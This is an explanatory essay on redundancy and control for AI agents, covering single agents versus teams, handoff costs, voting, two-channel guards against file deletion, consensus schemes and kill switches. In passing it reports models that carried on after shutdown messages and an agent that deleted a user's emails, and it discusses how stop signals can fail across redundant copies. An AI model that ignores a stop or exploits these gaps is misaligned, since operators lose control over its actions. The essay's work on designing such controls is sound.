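Tran and Kiela tested four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require combining several facts. They gave one agent and several kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. In the "chain", agents handled successive parts of the question. In the "debate", two agents criticised each other's answers, and in the "ensemble", several answered independently and a judge chose among them. Averaging over models and question sets gives these accuracies:

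| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The ensemble is the closest of these to voting. It did badly when each member had little time to think, but had almost caught up with the single agent at 10,000 tokens, where the single agent had stopped improving. The single agent used fewer tokens than the limit allowed, so it used less compute for about the same accuracy.

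Ao and colleagues found much larger losses when agents passed a problem from one to the next. On 200 multiple-choice questions, gpt-4.1-mini was right 90.7 percent of the time alone, 41.2 percent in a relay of two agents and 22.5 percent in a relay of five. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent, so the longest relay had lost nearly all the useful information. A three-agent relay scored 43.5 percent normally and 75.2 percent when its agents passed on probabilities, so much of the loss depended on what they passed on. These results are evidence against careless handoffs but not much evidence about voting, because the agents in a relay aren't redundant.

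New information can help when more discussion can't. In another test, a tool for looking up facts raised accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 percent. By the same reasoning, running the program it wrote can raise the limit on what an agent can achieve, but rereading its own work can't.

### When a fresh agent is worth the handoff

Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, however long that context becomes. They also tested imperfect use of context by replacing part of it with random tokens. A single agent still did better than a chain when 30 percent of the context was replaced, but the chain was clearly better at 70 percent.

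Anchan and Sen (2026) argue in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that much of the disagreement comes from ignoring one of two problems. As a single agent works, its context fills up and its accuracy falls, which they call the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids this but has to work from a summary that may leave something out, which they call the handoff tax.

They measure both as losses that add up across steps. A step that succeeds with probability q has a loss of −ln q, and a task with total loss L succeeds with probability e^(−L). In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger of financial transactions. It starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and each transaction adds 400 tokens. The loss on each transaction is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. A handoff uses a 300-token note and adds a loss of 0.02.

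Suppose a fresh agent takes over after every transaction. At transaction t, a single agent would have 400(t − 1) − 300 more tokens in its context than a fresh one, which costs an extra 0.002(t − 1) − 0.0015. This extra cost averages 0.001L − 0.0015 over transactions 2 to L, where L is the total number of transactions. Handing off is worthwhile when this average exceeds 0.02, which requires at least 22 transactions in total.

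Fewer handoffs work better. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is about

√(2 × handoff loss ÷ extra loss from each step's tokens),

which here is √(0.04/0.002), or between four and five. The model then gives these chances of reconciling the whole ledger correctly:

| Transactions | One agent | Fresh agent every transaction | Fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
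| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If accuracy didn't depend on context length, every handoff would do harm with no benefit, and the single agent would never do worse. The two theorems describe this case.

Handoff losses also explain why the Hanoi puzzle was well suited to giving each step to a new agent. If each handoff has a loss of h, a task split this way into L steps succeeds with probability at most e^(−(L − 1)h), however good the voting is. A task with a million steps therefore needs a loss of around one in a million or less at each handoff. Meyerson and colleagues' agents could achieve this because they passed on the position of every disk, which left nothing out.

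### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on real ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000. Some transactions referred to a transaction from several steps earlier only by its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. One system used a single agent throughout, and the other started a fresh agent after every five transactions.

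The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7 percent with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71 percent with over 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen used a separate set of 100 ledgers. After twelve transactions, they ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once starting from a note. The estimated tax was 0.036, which lowers the chance of success by about 3.5 percent at each handoff, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true tax could be zero.

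From these measurements, the model predicted that fresh agents would start to do better at about ten transactions. It also predicted how often each system would process a whole ledger correctly:

| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Fresh agents: predicted | Fresh agents: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

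These figures leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. Fresh agents also got the final balance exactly right more often, 64 percent of the time compared with 49 percent at 20 transactions, and 10 percent compared with 0 percent at 100.

The predictions were close, but Anchan and Sen chose how to analyse the data only after all the runs had finished, so this wasn't a strict test. They also ran no ledgers shorter than the predicted crossover, where the single agent was expected to do better. Splitting the work slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and a system that gets one long ledger in ten right is still useless for accounting. The experiment didn't include voting.

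Splitting the work among fresh agents did reduce the amount of input processed. With 100 transactions, both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent processed 2 million tokens of input because it reread its growing context at every step, while the fresh agents processed about 200,000. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the fresh agents wrote twice as much as the single agent, mainly because of the notes.

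An earlier pilot by Anchan and Sen bears more directly on control. They put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an instruction and an arithmetic problem. The model's arithmetic error rate hardly changed, from 5.5 percent at the shortest length to 6 percent at the longest. But the share of answers that ignored the instruction to end with a line in a particular format rose from 0 to 25.5 percent. Of the 51 answers that ignored it, 47 still had the right number. Similarly, an agent could stay good at tidying files while becoming less likely to follow an early instruction to ask before deleting anything. The pilot's instruction was still in the context, unlike Summer Yue's, but giving each fresh agent the instruction again should help in both cases.

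### More samples or more thinking

For a single step, the company could pay for N separate answers and take a vote, or let one agent think N times as long. Anchan and Sen show that each option approaches a minimum error rate as N grows. The minimum for voting is set by the errors that the samples share, and the minimum for longer thinking by the errors the model makes however long it thinks. With enough samples, voting is more accurate if the shared errors are rarer than the errors that remain after unlimited thinking.

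In the common-shock model, the shared error rate is ρε, where ε is the error rate of one sample and ρ is the correlation between samples. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a model that errs 16.1 percent of the time on a basic budget and 8 percent with unlimited thinking. Voting then wins in the long run if ρ is below 8/16.1, or about 0.5. Their formulas give these error rates:

| Budget, in multiples of one sample | One agent thinking longer | Vote, ρ = 0.2 | Vote, ρ = 0.8 |
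|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 3.5% | 13.0% |
| Unlimited | 8.0% | 3.2% | 12.9% |

The pairwise correlation between samples' errors limits how often most samples fail together. If single samples are wrong 5.5 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.12, most samples will fail together at most 3.1 percent of the time. A developer who finds that extra thinking never gets errors below 4 percent can expect voting to make fewer errors with enough samples, whatever causes the overlap. Where runs of one model repeat nearly all the same errors, as in Li and Hai's tests, the developer should use longer thinking or different information instead.

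Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, give a related condition for weak agents whose votes pass through several layers of groups. A team beats one agent on the same budget when accuracy improves faster with more agents than with more computation for a single agent. They tested this only in simulations.

Bohan Tang and colleagues proved in 2025 that the advantage of a team of agents over a single agent grows without limit as tasks get longer. Anchan and Sen point out that the proof allows the team several independent attempts at every step without counting the extra compute. It therefore doesn't show that a team does better than a single agent given the same compute.

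### Who designs the split

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems that automatically organise teams of agents with a much simpler method that uses redundancy: one model answers several times, and the most common answer wins. The simple vote did better in almost every case, often for less than a tenth of the cost.

The exception was a task about investors' transactions, where the necessary prices were hard to find in long tables. The best automatic system improved on the simple vote by only 6.6 percentage points, at five times the cost. A human expert then designed a team in which separate agents looked up the prices and did the calculations for each investor, while ordinary code coordinated them. With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 57.0 to 96.5 percent, and the cost rose only from $478 to $555.

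The same design raised a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 26.1 to 36.1 percent, but GPT-4o only from 22.1 to 22.6 percent. GPT-4o kept making mistakes in price lookups and calculations, even when each agent had only a small part of the work. Splitting a task can shorten the context each agent has to handle, but each agent must still be able to do its own part.

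## Redundant checks that trigger a stop

Voting on every step uses redundancy to keep a job going. The company with the file store could also use redundancy to decide when to stop the job, by computing each decision more than once and halting whenever the results differ.

### Halting on a disagreement or outvoting it

When two computations disagree about a file and there is no third to break the tie, the agent can only hold the file for a person to look at. With three, it can follow the majority, or it can still hold every file on which they aren't unanimous. If each computation errs independently on 1 percent of 100,000 files, these designs compare as follows:

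| Design | Wrong decisions | Files held for a person |
|---|---|---|
| One computation | 1,000 | 0 |
| Two, holding the file if they disagree | 10 | 1,980 |
| Three, following the majority | 30 | 0 |
| Three, holding the file unless all agree | 0.1 | 2,970 |

Two computations that halt when they disagree make a third as many wrong decisions as three that vote, because a majority acts on two matching errors even when the third computation is right. Two computations also cost less to run than three, but somebody has to review the 1,980 files on which they disagree. Every design misses errors that all its computations share.

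Halting is better when doing nothing is safe. A draft that stays in the store for another week does no harm. A spacecraft can't stop halfway through its ascent, which is a good reason for the Shuttle's four main computers to outvote a faulty one and keep flying. One job can include both situations. The file-store agent can safely halt before it moves a folder, but not between moving it and repairing the links to it.

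### A complex channel beside a simple one

The two computations don't have to be alike. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much software was free of faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it might contain no design faults.

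In *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2010) worked out how much reliability an assessor can claim for a two-channel system. If both channels are complex, the assessor can't just multiply their failure rates, because difficult situations tend to make both fail.

A very simple channel lets the assessor ask whether it contains any fault at all, instead of how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails when it is needed, and pB the probability that the simple channel isn't perfect. The argument has four steps:

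1. The pair can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, which is that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. The probability that the pair fails is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails this time and the simple channel is imperfect.
4. The simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever situation comes up. Knowing that it has one therefore reveals nothing about whether the complex channel will fail this time, so the assessor can multiply the two probabilities.

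The pair therefore fails with probability at most pA × pB.

For the file store, the complex channel is the agent, and the simple channel could be a guard, a short program that blocks the deletion of any file on the lawyers' list of files to keep. If the agent tries to delete a listed file in one job out of 1,000, and the guard has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the probability that a job destroys a listed file is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

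That figure averages over the guards the company might have built. If 100 companies each had a guard of this quality, about 99 would never lose a listed file this way. The other might lose a listed file every 1,000 jobs, as if it had no guard.

Both channels can still fail together if their designers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability, C, that such a mistake exists and makes both channels useless. The bound becomes

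C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the two channels if there is no shared mistake. They consider 10⁻⁵ a reasonable value for C and 10⁻³ for each of the others, which gives 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Making both channels ten times better would cut the product a hundredfold, but it would lower the total by only 9 percent. In the file store, C includes the chance that the lawyers left something off their list, and it is probably much higher than 10⁻⁵.

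The two channels also need different kinds of evidence. Testers can estimate the complex channel's failure rate by running it on randomly chosen, realistic cases, which works for rates down to about one in 10,000. To support a claim that the simple channel is perfect, engineers would usually need a computer-checked proof that the program meets its specification, as well as extensive testing. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim, and the engineers must then replace the channel.

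### What needless stops cost

A system that either channel can stop will also stop whenever either one raises a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count needless stops as failures too. The guard's average rate of needless stops is at most

(the probability that it has a fault of this kind) × (how often it would stop needlessly if it did).

Suppose the company runs 10,000 jobs a year and the agent tries to delete a listed file in ten of them. A guard with a 1 percent chance of missing such attempts reduces the expected losses from ten files a year to 0.1. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the guard has a fault that would make it halt 5 percent of jobs needlessly. The fault would cause 500 needless stops a year, so the expected number is 0.01 × 500, or five. Needless stops outnumber losses because they can happen on any job, while a file can be lost only when the agent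 tries to delete one.

If a lost file costs $50,000 and a needless stop costs $100, the guard reduces the expected yearly cost from $500,000 to $5,500. The company would be better off without the guard only if a needless stop cost more than $99,000.

A needless stop can be serious on an aircraft. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had received readings that showed the plane rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such readings physically implausible and treated them as a sign of a failed data connection, so the system automatically reset the connection. But the readings were correct, and the reset blanked the displays.

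The monitor worked as its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers should have set a stricter condition for the alarm and a less drastic response to it.

### What an agent's simple channel could check

Flight 903 also shows a limit of the argument about perfection. Engineers can prove that a program detects roll rates above 40 degrees per second, but they cannot prove the rule that a high roll rate means a broken connection. Littlewood and Rushby see no credible way to estimate the probability that such a rule is perfect. The rule is a model of the outside world that is sometimes wrong, and its error rate adds to the error rate of the program that applies it.

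The most promising rules for an agent are ones that ordinary code can apply without interpreting anything. The file-store guard could refuse a deletion if:

- the file is on the lawyers' list;
- the file's real location is outside the store;
- the agent has already deleted fifty files since a person last approved its work; or
- an operator has pressed the stop button.

The guard would need to work out each file's real location itself. If it relied on the agent's list of folders, it would repeat the agent's error of treating shortcuts as folders. Littlewood and Rushby also recommend checking the properties that make a system safe, rather than whether each part follows its instructions. An agent can carry out every instruction correctly and still lose a contract because the instructions were wrong, so the guard should check that the listed files still exist.

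However, no short program can tell whether a draft is abandoned. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, note that even specifying a correct result is hard for general-purpose agents. They expect that systems built mostly from AI will often need more AI to check them. The checker is then a second complex channel that may share the agent's mistakes, so the company can no longer multiply the two probabilities.

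The company could fall back on a crude rule, such as holding every draft that someone has opened in the past five years. Ordinary code can apply that rule without error, but the rule would hold many files that the agent was right to delete.

Simple checks suit other tasks better because a solution can be hard to find but easy to check. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, a few lines of code could have rejected every illegal move. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to rely on external checks like this, and they regard aligning opaque AI models as an intractable problem. If a checker has to use AI, they want it to differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. Building such a checker to judge, for example, whether a draft is abandoned may be about as hard as building a better agent.

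### When a majority overrules the brake

Another proposal requires agreement among several complex modules before the system acts. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) borrows this method from distributed computing. In a Byzantine fault, a component may do anything, including send different answers to different parts of the system. To tolerate f faulty modules, the method needs 3f + 1 modules in total and agreement from 2f + 1 of them.

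To tolerate one faulty module, a system needs four modules, three of which must agree. Any two groups of three share at least two modules, and at least one of those is sound. A sound module won't vote for conflicting decisions, so two conflicting decisions can't both get three votes. This requires four times the computation of a single module, plus time for the modules to exchange messages.

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car with five modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth mistakes it for a person and votes to brake. The other four outvote it, and the car drives on. This is the right result here, but the votes would be the same if the object were a person and only the fifth module had identified it correctly.

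deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off. Requiring several modules to raise an alarm prevents unnecessary stops, but the system may then miss a danger that only one specialised module can detect. As an illustration, suppose each of five modules independently misses a person 10 percent of the time and sees one who isn't there 1 percent of the time:

| Votes needed to brake | Chance of missing a person | Chance of braking for nothing |
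|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 8.1% | almost 0 |

A majority vote misses a person almost 900 times as often as a system in which any module can apply the brakes. Requiring two votes is a good compromise in this example, and deVadoss and Artzt mention that safety engineers often choose two out of three.

Requiring consensus among modules is conservative when the action is deleting a file, because the system does nothing unless enough of them agree. When the action is braking, the same requirement makes it harder to stop. A system that needs a large majority to go ahead and only one or two votes to stop would be conservative in both cases.

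The paper leaves open what happens when the modules can't agree. It suggests that future work could develop a formal procedure for handing such cases to a person or switching to a safe mode. A person could settle a dispute about a file, but a car would need the safe mode because a person couldn't decide fast enough. The paper reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that modules with the same flawed objective could all agree on a bad decision.

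### Checkers that hold back an answer

Watts and Sokol's scheme releases an answer only if at least k of n checkers approve it, and their formulas let a developer calculate what a stricter threshold costs. If a checker approves a certain kind of answer with probability a, the probability P that an answer of that kind passes is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

(the number of ways to choose i checkers from n) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

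Let b be the share of the model's answers that are bad, and let P_g and P_b be the probabilities that a good and a bad answer pass. The share of released answers that are bad is then

bP_b / (bP_b + (1 − b)P_g).

If one check costs c times as much as writing an answer, the average cost of each released answer, in multiples of an unchecked one, is

(1 + nc) / (bP_b + (1 − b)P_g).

In their maths test, 62 percent of the answers were bad. Checkers approved 72.9 percent of the time when the answer was good and 20.6 percent when it was bad, and a check cost 0.293 times as much as an answer. With six checkers, the formulas give:

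| Approvals needed | Released answers that are bad | Cost | Chance that an answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 4.6 | 60% |
| 3 | 15% | 6.5 | 43% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 8.8 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.08% | 48 | 6% |

The row for three approvals matches the experiment's results. The stricter rows are probably too optimistic because the formulas assume that all bad answers are equally convincing. Some fool the checkers more often than others, and these make up a growing share of the failures as the threshold rises. Watts and Sokol's second estimate gives each sampled answer its own approval rate. On that estimate, making failures ten times rarer adds 9.9 times the cost of an unchecked answer, compared with 3.8 times on the simpler one.

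The scheme never stops by itself, because the model keeps writing new answers until one passes. That is a weakness when a request has no good answer or the model can't find one. With four approvals needed, a bad answer passes 1.9 percent of the time, so the system would release one after about 53 attempts on average. If it gave up after ten attempts and called a person, it would release a bad answer in about 17 percent of such cases. Repeated rejections are also a warning that something is wrong with the request.

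The consensus sampling method of Kalai and colleagues gives no answer after R rejections. If the chance of accepting an output on each try is Z, it gives no answer with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. A lower R makes the method safer but less useful. If the developers assume that only one of the models is safe, a single hostile model can exploit this limit to force the method to give no answer every time.

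A version of the method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* gives up less often. When it has rejected every candidate, it tosses a coin to decide whether to return one of them anyway. In the earlier example with two safe models and one that always gives the bad answer, the original method never returned the bad answer. With five tries, this version would return it about 0.7 percent of the time. That could be acceptable for a chatbot that has to reply, but it would be a poor rule for deleting files, where giving no answer does little harm.

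### Stopping every copy

Governments and companies increasingly expect an agent's operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions, using mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. Those mechanisms have to work outside the agent's reasoning. In a case study of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommended that kill switches run on a control system separate from the agent.

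Interventions can also vary in severity. IBM's "containment ladder" starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that permanently shuts it down. For the file store, the company might slow the agent down after a few odd deletions and cut off its access if it tries to delete a listed file. Needless interventions are less disruptive when the first steps are mild, so the company can make the alarms more sensitive.

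To make reversal easier, Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions into chunks that operators can undo as a unit. If the file-store agent treats moving a folder and repairing its links as one chunk, an operator who interrupts it halfway can put the folder back. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs can best do this, and that may be a cloud provider rather than the company.

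Redundancy makes this harder because an agent stopped by an operator can look just like one that has failed. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that a supervising program could restart or replace a module that disagrees with the others too often. A restarted module would then get the task's current state from the others and rejoin them. If a stop message reaches only one of the three file-store agents, the other two will outvote it, and the supervising program may replace the stopped agent with a copy that never received the message.

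Sending the message to every agent separately isn't reliable either. If each message has a 99 percent chance of getting through, at least one of 50 agents will miss it about 40 percent of the time. That figure doesn't include agents that receive the message and carry on, as some models did in shutdown tests.

The company can avoid these problems by putting the stop at a point that all the agents' actions have to pass through. If every deletion goes through one guard, closing it stops all the agents from deleting anything, including any that start later. The operator should also switch off the program that replaces failed agents, or new copies will keep running and spending money even though they can't delete anything. The company might add a second way to cut off access to the store in case the guard fails. Either one should be enough to stop the deletions, just as either protection system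 at Sizewell B can shut down the reactor.

An incident in February 2005 shows the danger of making a warning depend on the state of the other channels. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two of its four engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one the system had rated healthier couldn't send its commands. A backup system should have produced a low-fuel warning, but the cockpit display showed that warning only if both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the backup trigger the warning regardless of the state of the two computers.
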